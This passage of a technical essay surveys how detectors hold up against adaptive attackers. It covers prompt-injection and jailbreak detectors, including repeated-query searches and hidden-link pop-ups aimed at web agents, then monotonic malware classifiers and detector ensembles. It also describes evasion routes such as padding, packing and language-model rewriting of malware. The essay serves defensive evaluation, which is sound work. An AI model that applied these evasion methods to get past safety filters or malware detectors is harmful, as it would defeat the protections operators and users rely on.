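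This reply is right about robustness, but a company deciding whether to buy a detector may reasonably care how much effort an attack takes. That objection matters little here, because the median successful search against each of the four detectors took between 21 and 46 queries. Those medians leave out failed searches, but most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, which few serious attackers would find prohibitive.

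This was more feedback than many attackers would get. Anyone can download Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard and read their scores on a private copy, but Model Armor is proprietary. Observing the whole system is harder, because someone who hides instructions on a web page can't normally watch a stranger's agent read them.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested how much that feedback matters. A language model had ten attempts to jailbreak a small open model on each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on 72 when it could read the replies and on 70 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. With a defence that rewrote the prompt and checked the response, the figures were 48 and 41. A single prompt from a fixed set had succeeded on 33 requests without the defence and 11 with it.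 Most of the attacker's advantage over the single prompt therefore came from making repeated attempts. The test covered only one small model, and results could differ for detectors that return a numerical score.

The study's weakest assumption is that the system does nothing to an attacker whose attempts fail. A real operator might close the account, alert an analyst or require a person to approve risky actions, so even 21 queries could be risky for an attacker without a private copy of the system to practise on.

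Many real attackers don't adapt. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, which is useful against anyone who copies a known prompt. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence. Their results refute claims of robustness but don't show how often a detector would fail in use, because that also depends on how many attackers persist.

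They also do not show that every possible defence fails. The researchers left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading outside material, because the attack could not have worked in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter withstands this attacker, but the attacks were not a random sample of everything an attacker could try.

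### Testing in late 2026

Testing has improved since then, though unevenly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests for detecting prompt injections on web pages, reports false positive rates and includes a track in which one model diagnoses each failed attack and another revises it. Other work still uses attackers who never adapt, with that limitation stated. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) assumes an attacker who receives no feedback. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does not test adaptive attackers, but it measures jailbreak detectors at false positive rates of 5% and 1%.

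Adaptive tests can change which defence looks best. On one of the two models that Bayoumi and colleagues tested, fixed attacks succeeded 7% of the time against one way of adding safety instructions to the prompt and 8% against another. When the attacker had ten attempts per request, those rates rose to 31% and 16%.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., November 2026) tested defences for agents that operate websites. The attacks used pop-ups with harmless wording and a malicious link that was not visible on screen, and the attacker could revise each page over ten rounds. Against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, these revisions raised the attack success rate from 16% to 81% for one type of agent and from 24% to 78% for the other. The average success rate across all defences was 92%, but adaptation explains only a small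 part of that, because most of the defences had already failed on at least 87% of runs with the fixed pages. Several of them had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older set with openly malicious wording, so a new kind of fixed attack was enough to defeat them.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate on the fixed pages fell to zero, but its false positive rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one type of agent and to 77% for the other. Without the false positive rates, the retraining would have looked completely effective.

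Designers still tend to test their own defences with a single adaptive attack. *MINE* (2026) tests its defence, which removes suspicious passages from documents, against an attacker who knows the whole method and plants two passages in each document. The attack succeeded 5% of the time on one dataset and 23% on another. This is a serious test, but Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had mostly run adaptive tests too.

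A defence can look robust only because the search for attacks against it failed. *RAISED* (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, then ran an automated attack against them. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly declines to count this as evidence of robustness.

For *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that shared notes while searching for prompt injections. The group reliably found injections that worked, even against models that had seemed robust, and more capable attackers did better against every target. Fixed injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and by autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent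 Gemini models and some Claude models. Stronger tests were hard to run because most researchers don't release their adaptive attacks, for fear of misuse, and the one openly available tool that Kurakin and colleagues could run rarely worked. Their tests covered models without separate detectors, but they show how quickly a result can become outdated when the attacker's tools improve.

### What a convincing test reports

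The following items draw on the recommendations in these studies and on the mistakes they uncovered:

- **Threat model:** stated precisely enough for someone else to refute the claim.
- **False positives:** the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate on realistic benign inputs, with the same threshold during the attack. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting it at 1%, though malware detection often needs a lower rate.
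- **Baselines:** the success of the same attack without the detector, and of fixed attacks with it.
- **Adaptation:** how the testers fitted the attack to the finished detector, and which approaches failed. If the designer changes the detector afterwards, the test has to start again.
- **Attacker budget:** the number of attempts, the computing power and the human effort, with success rates at several levels of each.
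- **Combined success:** the share of malicious inputs on which at least one attack worked. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they defeat the detector every time.
- **Signs of a blocked search:** whether success rises with the budget and reaches 100% when the attacker has no limits.
- **Working attacks:** confirmation that the altered programs, traffic or messages still do their harm.
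- **Access for others:** code, or a way to query the detector, so that people with no stake in the result can try to break it.

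## Limiting what the attacker can usefully change

A detector should base its decision on properties that attackers can't change in the direction that helps them without losing the attack's function. Ransomware, for example, can carry any file name and any amount of padding, but it has to read and overwrite its victim's files. The direction matters because many properties are easy to change only one way. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of digital signatures. Anyone can strip a signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from Microsoft, so a detector can safely treat Microsoft's signature as a sign that a program is benign.

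### Direction instead of size

Defences for image classifiers usually limit the size of the change instead. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains when such a limit makes sense. Suppose a phishing email carries a bank's logo, and a detector checks whether the logo matches the sender's domain. The attacker can alter the logo so that the detector fails to recognise it, but the recipient must still find it convincing, so the alteration must be small. Nobody inspects a program's bytes by eye, so a malware author can make large changes with little drawback. But *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a small change, such as the loss of a single JavaScript tag, can break a malicious PDF.

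A defence that only forces the attacker to make more changes may therefore achieve little. The hardened version of DREBIN that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded spreads its weights evenly over many features, so that a few edits can't outweigh the rest. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) attacked the same design by adding up to 100 code fragments from benign apps to each malicious app. With white-box access, the attack succeeded on all the malware that the detector had previously caught.

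### What real edits do to the features

A designer can also use the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for real attacks to find limits on the attacker. With them, the designer can work out whether the attacker can remove material or only add it, and which features are tied to behaviour the attacker must preserve. The conditions are also a reason to clean the input before computing any features. For example, one earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to the list of permissions that an app requests, but a defender can find permissions that the app never uses and ignore them.

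Unused permissions are one case of a semantic gap, which is content that the detector reads but the program never uses. The Windows program format allows whole sections of unused content. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compares them to pixels outside an image's cropping frame, which are in the file but never seen by a viewer. An attacker can fill such a section with benign-looking bytes until they outweigh the malicious ones. Removing unused content before scoring would close the gap, but malware authors can disguise a section so that it's hard to tell whether the program uses it.

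Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for the unintended changes that come with an edit, such as those from the extra libraries that a new function call may need. If δ is the intended change to the feature values and η is the side effect, an altered program x′ has the features

φ(x′) = φ(x) + δ + η.

The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

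Pierazzi and colleagues also prove when an attack on real objects can exist. At least one permitted change to the feature values must evade the detector, and this condition is also sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted change in a real object. A designer can therefore rule out evasion by a flagged file by proving that no permitted change to its feature values brings its score below the threshold. This proof needs no further argument about programs, provided that the permitted changes include every change that real edits can cause.

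### Why additions can't lower a monotonic score

A monotonic classifier is one whose malice score can never fall when a feature value rises. Let f be such a classifier, so that a file's score is s(x) = f(φ(x)), and suppose that the attacker's edits can raise feature values or leave them alone but never reduce them. The proof that no such edit evades the detector is short:

1. The detector flags the original file, so f(φ(x)) ≥ t.
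2. For every permitted version x′, each value in φ(x′) is at least as large as the matching value in φ(x).
3. Because f is monotonic, f(φ(x′)) ≥ f(φ(x)) ≥ t.

The detector therefore flags x′ as well. This holds however much the attacker adds and however many queries they make, even with white-box access. The result is a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the decision. Unlike certificates from randomised smoothing, it doesn't limit the size of the change. Side effects can only help the defender, since under the same assumption they can't reduce any feature value. The proof doesn't cover malware that the detector misses in its original form.

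Consider a detector that adds up the weights of the features present in a program and flags it at a score of 4 or more:

| Feature | Weight in an ordinary detector | Weight in a monotonic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts many files | 3 | 3 |
| Deletes old backups | 2 | 2 |
| Has a help menu | −1 | 0 |
| Has an uninstaller | −1 | 0 |

Ransomware with only the top two features scores 5 on both detectors. If its author adds a help menu and an uninstaller, the ordinary score falls to 3 and the ransomware passes, while the monotonic score stays at 5. But a legitimate backup tool may have all four features. The ordinary detector would score it 3 and let it through, while the monotonic detector would raise a false alarm. Raising the monotonic detector's threshold to 6 would prevent the false alarm but also miss the ransomware, so the designer has to find another feature that separates the two.

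The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. Suppose 20 of a program's 100 function calls are suspicious, and the attacker adds 300 harmless ones. The number of suspicious calls is still 20, but their share has fallen from 20% to 5%. A rule that flags programs with at least 15 suspicious calls still catches this one, but a rule that requires a share of at least 10% no longer does. An attacker can lower any such share by adding harmless content, without removing anything. Gimenez and colleagues therefore advise against histograms of byte values, which are among the standard features for Windows malware. Counts also have a drawback, since a benign program can accumulate many suspicious calls just by being large.

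### The cost of ignoring benign evidence

Incer and colleagues built a monotonic detector by examining 13 categories of features from an earlier system and asking in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They kept all or part of eight categories and dropped features such as network addresses and header metadata, which an attacker can change at will.

Several of the remaining features needed redesigning. Malware authors can switch packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents, so the detector records only whether it finds any packer. A program can load a library function in two ways, so one feature covers both. Counts of file operations became a series of yes/no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. For each trusted signer, a feature is 1 if that signer's signature is missing, so removing a signature can only raise the score.

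The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and covered 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. In five tests, each on files scanned after the training data, the monotonic detector averaged a true positive rate of 61.9% at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features reached 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, though it reflects both the dropped features and the monotonic constraint.

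A combined detector recovered most of the loss by flagging a file if either classifier did. It caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone caught 56%, and an attacker can't help that malware escape by adding to the files. Microsoft later adopted monotonic models for malware detection, and PEberus, a system of several detectors, includes one.

Fleshman and colleagues obtained the same property in neural networks by preventing any weight from being negative. They tested detectors that read a file's raw bytes, including MalConv, and spam filters that record which words a message contains. The attacker had white-box access but could only add content:

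| Detector | True positive rate, ordinary | True positive rate, non-negative | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Short byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words got every message past the ordinary 2006 filter. The non-negative version stopped this, but it missed far more spam, and the share of its alarms that were false rose from under 3% to almost 9%.

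The 0.6% for MalConv should have been zero. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, and because malware in the training data was shorter on average, the network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. When the attacker appended a section to a small file, the section replaced some of that padding. The edit added material to the file but removed a feature from the network's input, so the premise of the proof was false. Random bytes worked as well as benign-looking ones. As a simple fix, Fleshman and colleagues proposed giving the padding no weight. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending content.

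Constraining only the last layer of a multi-layer network is not enough, because added features can still cancel malicious evidence in an earlier layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of an Android detector, a white-box attack still succeeded every time. Constraining every layer stopped the attack but cut the detector's F1 score from 37.5% to 13.1%. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real, and is high only if both are. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, had looked for softer constraints that would recover the lost accuracy.

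Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback with a different architecture, MalSets. It turns each text string extracted from an app, such as a permission or a function name, into a list of 200 numbers, then takes the largest value in each position across all the strings. Adding a string can never lower these maximums, so the network that processes individual strings needs no constraint, and only the final layer must have non-negative weights. MalSets can also process strings that never appeared in its training data. Such strings made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period.

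They trained MalSets on Google Play apps from 2021, updated it each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Its F1 was 38.4%, compared with 23.9% for monotonic decision trees modelled on the detector by Incer and colleagues. Without the monotonic constraint, the same architecture reached 48.1%, but a white-box attack evaded it 96.5% of the time. None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, as the theorem already implied, because they only added features. The test confirms that MalSets is monotonic, but it doesn't show that real attackers will only add features.

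The advantage also depends on how well the defender's updates cover attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues let attacked apps enter the monthly updates, the unconstrained version learned to detect many of them, and its F1 under attack was 36.7%, close to that of MalSets. The unconstrained version's F1 fell to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep those apps out of the sample analysts labelled.

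Part of the performance lost to monotonicity comes from malware whose features all appear together in some benign app. A monotonic detector must score that app at least as high as the malware, as with the backup tool above. This was true of 32% of the malware with a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% with every string available. Better features can therefore reduce the loss, although the constraint still lowered MalSets' F1 by a fifth.

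### Features that the attack needs

Tong and colleagues looked in PDF malware for what they call conserved features, which an attacker can't change in either direction without breaking the malware. Their main attack, EvadeML, could insert, delete and swap parts of a file, and ran each version in an isolated environment to check that the malware still worked. One detector, SL2013, used 6,087 features describing a PDF's structure, of which only eight were conserved. Most of the eight related to the script that carries out the attack or the parts of the file that make the script run.

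Ordinary statistical methods don't reliably find these features. When Tong and colleagues used one to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. Many useful features reflect habits that attackers could easily change. For example, malicious PDFs often list no author, but anyone can fill in that field.

A detector that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on all 100 test files. On ordinary data, however, it missed 11% of malware at a false positive rate of 4%, because benign PDFs contain scripts too. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and retrained the detectors on simulated attacks that could change anything except the conserved ones. This table gives the share of test files on which EvadeML failed:

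| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on simulated attacks with no conserved features | 62% | 70% |
| Retrained with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

Retraining detectors on EvadeML looks about as good as using conserved features, but the retrained detectors were specialised to that attack. Most of them failed every time against MalGAN, which never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features. Tong and colleagues did not build the PDFs for the MalGAN test, but the attack should be feasible because it only adds features.

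Whether a feature is conserved also depends on how the software extracts it. In a test of another detector, Tong and colleagues wrote certain names in an alternative encoding that PDF readers accept but the feature extractor did not recognise. The malware kept the properties it needed, but the detector no longer registered them. A version of the detector that used only conserved features failed on every file, while a version that used them to guide retraining still caught 98%.

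### ERDALT: learning which features are safe

Building a detector of the kind Incer and colleagues proposed requires first working out which features an attacker can change. ERDALT, a framework by Gimenez and colleagues, learns this from examples of attacks and builds on a theorem about the structure of robust detectors.

P ≤ P′ means that the attacker's available edits can turn program P into P′. A detector is robust to those edits if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every P′ for which P ≤ P′. Gimenez and colleagues prove that every robust detector can be written as a preprocessing function g, which transforms the features, followed by a monotonic function that computes a score from the result. A designer can therefore consider only detectors with this structure without excluding any robust ones.

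The theorem guarantees that a suitable g exists for every robust detector, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because g can simply be the detector's own decision. Let g output 1 for every program that the detector flags and 0 for every other program. No available edit can turn a 1 into a 0, and the remaining step, which flags a program when g is 1, is trivially monotonic. This construction also avoids a gap in the published proof, which assumes that edits can't lower a robust detector's score, although the definition of robustness guarantees only that they can't reverse a decision to flag.

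ERDALT searches for g among linear functions, whose outputs are weighted sums of the original features. If L is the table of weights, the preprocessed features are Lφ(P). Each training example of an attack gives a difference δ = φ(P′) − φ(P) between the features of a program before and after an edit. Training has three aims:

- The detector should classify programs correctly.
- Lδ should contain no negative values, so that the known edits can't reduce any preprocessed feature.
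- L should be close to diagonal, so that most outputs resemble a single original feature.

A neural network constrained to be monotonic then turns Lφ(P) into a score.

Suppose that an attacker can replace the function CreateFile with a similar one, CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile falls by 1 and the count of CreateFileEx rises by 1, so neither change is blocked by treating the counts separately. Their sum changes by −1 + 1 = 0. ERDALT can learn to use that sum, and the replacement then achieves nothing. For a sequence of edits with differences δ₁, …, δₙ,

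Lφ(P′) = Lφ(P) + Lδ₁ + … + Lδₙ ≥ Lφ(P),

and the monotonic network can't lower the score.

This proof requires the set of possible differences to be finite, and training must enforce the constraint on each one. An edit missing from the examples may still evade the detector. Byte histograms also violate the assumption, because the effect of adding the same block of data depends on the size of the file. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT "empirically robust" and reserve "certifiably" for monotonic detectors built on suitable features.

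Gimenez and colleagues trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, and tested them on 55,000 malicious and 4,611 benign ones. The defences could also learn from 1,033 attack examples. To measure robustness, they took 200 malicious files that each detector had caught and ran eight black-box attacks on each file, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. The table shows how many files the detector still caught under all eight attacks. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. The detectors used the standard EMBER features unless stated otherwise.

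| Detector | AUC without attack | Files that withstood every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear preprocessing, ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, features selected from attack examples | 95.2% | 100% |
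| Random forest, 40 hand-picked features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic trees, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2% | 100% |

The monotonic network without preprocessing was less robust than the ordinary one, which confirms that the constraint helps little when attackers can reduce the features. Adding the linear layer made a large difference. But a random forest did better than ERDALT on both measures after Gimenez and colleagues removed every feature that had decreased in any attack example. Adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on attacks generated against it, gave tree-based detectors an AUC of about 97.6% and stopped about 95% of attacks.

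The random forest's perfect result isn't guaranteed to hold, because the forest isn't monotonic and an added feature might still lower its score. None of the 200 files evaded it, but the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, even for these eight attacks. All the attacks came from one software package, and none was designed around ERDALT's linear layer. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it gives little idea of how many threats each detector would catch at the very low false positive rates that malware detection needs.

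### When the attacker can do more than add

Everything proved about monotonic detectors depends on the attacker being unable to reduce the features. In the ransomware example, if the attacker hides the code that deletes backups, the monotonic score falls from 5 to 3, just as the ordinary score would, and the file passes.

Packing can have this effect because a packed program keeps its code compressed or encrypted until it runs, so a detector that reads the file may no longer find the original bytes or library functions. Incer and colleagues count a packer as suspicious and assume that attackers who already use one would lose too much by giving it up. This covers removing a packer, but adding one to an unpacked file can raise one feature and lower many others. Their detector is less exposed than one that only reads files, because many of its features come from running the program. Fleshman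 and colleagues leave packing out of their threat model and recommend running packed files to see what they do.

Obfuscation, which makes code harder to analyse without changing what it does, causes similar trouble. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* (2025) notes that malware can show behaviour at runtime that is hard to infer from the file. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscation and feature removal are feasible on Android but exclude them from their tests. Removing benign features can't help an attacker against MalSets, but they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

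Some removals are easy even without the source code. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) reports that the Windows program format has enough redundancy for attackers to insert, remove or replace content while the program keeps working. But Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing an imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. The premise is therefore more plausible for a customer with a finished program than for the person who wrote it.

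Language models weaken this protection further. The source-code rewriting that *LLMalMorph* tested doesn't have to preserve the old features. A rewritten function may call different library functions or produce different byte sequences, so some feature values will decrease while others increase. The agents that Anthropic observed rebuilding malware had the same freedom. Neither Gimenez and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues tested their detectors against this kind of rewriting, so their results don't show how much protection would remain. Preprocessing that combines interchangeable functions should help with substitutions that appeared in training, but a language model can produce others.

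Behavioural features should withstand rewriting better. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonic classifiers to the log of a program's actions. Each new entry can raise the malice score but never lower it, so the attacker can't hide malicious actions by adding harmless ones. Malware can still hold back when it detects that it is running in an analyst's test environment. If the detector runs on the victim's computer instead, malware can hold back only by giving up the attack, but the detector must raise the alarm before the damage is done.

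The premise is weakest for text. Fleshman and colleagues claim only that their spam filter resists added words, since a spammer can also write a completely new message. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features might include a link or an attachment in spam, and particular commands in an attack on a database. Many benign messages also contain links, so a filter would still need to find other differences, which the attacker may be able to change.

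## Combining several detectors

Monotonic detectors and detectors that watch a program run have different weaknesses, so designers often use several detectors and combine their outputs into one decision. Such a combination is an ensemble, and what an attacker has to defeat depends on the combining rule:

- **Averaging:** The ensemble flags an input if the detectors' average score reaches a threshold. The attacker has to lower only the average, so a very low score from one detector can offset high scores from others.
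- **Majority vote:** The ensemble flags an input if more than half of the detectors do. Against five detectors, the attacker has to evade three.
- **Any-alarm rule:** The ensemble flags an input if at least one detector does. The attacker has to evade every detector with the same input.
- **Cascade:** The detectors run in a fixed order, and each one either decides or passes the input to the next. If the early detectors can only raise alarms, the attacker has to evade all of them, as under the any-alarm rule. If an early detector can also clear an input, the attacker may never face the later ones.

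### What independent failures would be worth

The argument for ensembles is that detectors with different features or training data make different mistakes. To evade the ensemble, an attacker has to fool enough of them with the same input. An edit that lowers one detector's score may leave another's unchanged or even raise it, so evading the ensemble should be harder than evading any single member.

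Suppose that an attack evades each of five detectors 10% of the time, and that each detector wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs. If all these failures are independent, the rates are:

| Rule | Detectors to evade | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Majority vote of five | 3 | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Any-alarm rule with five | 5 | 0.001% | 4.9% |

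Under the any-alarm rule, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, but the false positive rate is 1 − 0.99⁵. To hold the combined rate at 1%, each detector's false positive rate must be about 0.2%. The designer can raise the thresholds to achieve this, but that makes each detector easier to evade. If the attack then evaded each one 30% of the time, it would evade all five 0.24% of the time. That is 243 times the figure in the table, though still far below the 10% for a single detector.

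If exactly the same inputs fool all five detectors, the attack succeeds 10% of the time under any of these rules, so the four extra detectors add no protection.

Even a partial overlap in what detectors miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose that 5% of attacks evade all five detectors for a shared reason, such as encryption that hides a program's contents, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each detector still misses 10% of attacks, but the any-alarm rule now misses just over 5%, about 5,000 times as many as with full independence. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot would not bring the rate below 5%, and could add false alarms.

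This arithmetic also treats each attack as one random attempt, but an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that all the detectors miss. Let Eᵢ(x) be the set of permitted versions of a malicious input x that evade detector i. The any-alarm rule is certain to stop the attacker only if no version is in all of these sets. A search guided by the detectors' responses might find a small overlap that random attempts may never hit. The attacker whom Sophos investigated had set up two companies' products side by side, which would let an agent check each new version of the malware against both.

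### How often attacks transfer

An attack transfers if an input made to evade one detector also evades another. Rullo notes that transfer is more likely when the two detectors use similar models and training data. This fits the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that most files evading one academic classifier also evaded another, while few evaded commercial products.

Attacks can transfer between two detectors much better in one direction than in the other. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025), altered the features of malware traffic to evade several types of detector. On one dataset, traffic altered to evade logistic regression, a simple linear method, also evaded a decision tree 82% of the time, while traffic altered to evade the tree evaded logistic regression only 4% of the time. On a second dataset, the figures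 were 72% and 34%. A designer who had measured only the 4% might conclude that the two detectors fail on different inputs, but an attacker could often evade both by targeting logistic regression. On the first dataset, the attacks on logistic regression also evaded four standard ensembles between 74% and 96% of the time.

A low transfer rate can also mislead because it usually covers only finished files. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares two ways of using an attack learned on a surrogate detector. Of the evasive files made on the surrogate and submitted unchanged to one new detector, 4.2% got through. The learned attack succeeded 41.1% of the time when the researchers ran it directly on the new detector, where it could keep choosing edits. Testing only the unchanged files would have made the two detectors seem to have little in common.

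Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found that attacks refined over many steps tended to overfit the surrogate model, and that a simple one-step attack transferred better to other models. Testing an ensemble only with attacks highly tuned to one member may therefore make the members look more independent than they are.

Attackers can also build ensembles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attacker trained several surrogate models with different architectures and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This succeeded against the target more often than using a single surrogate, but it did not guarantee evasion of a defender with a lot of computing power.

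### Attacking the ensemble as one detector

Transfer helps an attacker who can practise on only one member. An attacker with access to the whole ensemble doesn't need it. Under the any-alarm rule, if detector j has score sⱼ and threshold tⱼ, the ensemble flags an input whenever

max over j of (sⱼ(x) − tⱼ) ≥ 0.

That maximum is itself a score, so the ensemble is a single detector, and the attacker can run an ordinary search against it.

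He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with three detectors of altered images, none designed to work with the others. One was a neural network that examined the image, and another was a network that examined the classifier's internal calculations. The third measured how far those calculations strayed from the usual pattern for ordinary images. He and colleagues first attacked each detector separately, with white-box access, and counted how often the results evaded the others:

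| Attack made for | Evades image network | Evades internal network | Evades pattern detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Internal network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Pattern detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The pattern detector added little, since attacks on either network nearly always evaded it as well. Attacks on one network evaded the other less often. But when He and colleagues searched for images that evaded all three at once, the necessary changes were only about 60% larger than with no detector (0.18 compared with 0.11 on their scale) and still imperceptible.

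Warren He and colleagues also attacked two ensembles whose members were supposed to compensate for each other's weaknesses. One of them, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on an image, on a version with fewer colours and on a smoothed version, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.7% accuracy against attacks that ignored the defence, but He's team evaded it on every image. For handwritten digits, this required changes 23% larger than those that defeated colour reduction alone. For colour photographs the changes were smaller, which suggests that the search against colour reduction had not found the smallest changes that would work.

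The other ensemble had 21 classifiers, one general and 20 specialised in different groups of digits. The attack again succeeded on every image, with changes 81% larger than for a single classifier. All the classifiers that could recognise the attacker's chosen digit gave the same wrong answer.

*ATHENA* (2020) takes the opposing view, arguing that two or three members could hardly cover every attack but a large and varied set could, because its members would complement each other. It trained each member on images altered by a different transformation and found that the best transformation depended on the attack. The 21 classifiers that He and colleagues defeated are evidence against relying on numbers alone, although those classifiers differed mainly in which digits they covered. A defender also needs a stronger property than variety across known attacks, which is that no single input fools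 enough members at once to defeat the ensemble.

He and colleagues refuted the general claim that several weak defences combine into a strong one. Nasr and colleagues reported the same for stacked prompt filters, with less detail. Neither result rules out a useful malware ensemble, since He and colleagues attacked image detectors and did not have to keep a program working. But they judged the ensembles by how much more an attacker had to change an image to evade them, and the size of the change matters less for malware.

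### When an average is worse than every member

An any-alarm ensemble whose members keep their thresholds catches everything that any member catches. Averaging offers no such assurance. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed an example with two detectors and two inputs. In terms of malware, suppose that both files below are malicious and that a detector flags any file with a score of at least zero:

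| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| File B | −3 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose two detectors each catch a different one of two malicious files. Averaging their scores can miss both files, without the attacker changing either, if the detector that is wrong about each file is more confident than the one that is right. A system that picks one detector at random for each input can do no worse than its worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that averaging has no such worst-case guarantee, even if every member is robust, but not that it is inherently more vulnerable.

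Something similar happened with real Android malware. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) averaged an ordinary neural network with each of four networks trained in other ways. They attacked each pair under three limits on how many features could be changed. In 5 of the 12 tests, the average caught less malware than either network alone. For one pair, with up to 50 changed features, the networks caught 11.4% and 10.6% of the malware separately and 9.5% when averaged. In all five cases the average had the same false positive rate as the ordinary network, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the loss. The researchers attribute it to the single averaged score, which an attacker can push down gradually without having to fool each network.

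A designer can instead choose the members' weights with an attacker in mind. Zhuang and colleagues' NashAE treats this choice as a game in which the attacker picks a mix of attack methods to maximise their success rate and the defender picks weights to minimise it. NashAE caught roughly 75% to 80% of altered samples when the attacker could adjust the mix. An earlier ensemble, Omni, caught over 80% of a fixed mix on one of the datasets, but only 22% once the attacker could adjust it. The evidence for NashAE is limited because its attacker could only reweight methods that the designers had chosen. Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks altered features, not actual traffic.

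### PEberus and a shared blind spot

Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition tested ensembles against independent attackers who edited real files. To qualify, a detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%, and return a result within five seconds. Competing teams then tried to get 50 malware files past each detector. They saw only the detector's labels, and every altered file had to behave like the original when run.

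The winning defence was PEberus, which Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020), in *Against All Odds*, built from varied components under the any-alarm rule:

- Three simple checks looked for signs of padding: data in the gaps between a file's sections, an unusually large block at its end, and duplicate sections.
- Four tree-based models used features from the EMBER dataset, without the easily altered header features. They differed in which other features they used, how much of the file they read, and whether their training data came from 2017 or 2018.
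- A monotonic model counted short byte patterns.
- A set of signatures matched known malware families.
- A query monitor compared each file with those that the system had already flagged.

The ten components share a total false positive rate of 1%. If their false alarms were independent and equally common, each could have a rate of only about 0.1%.

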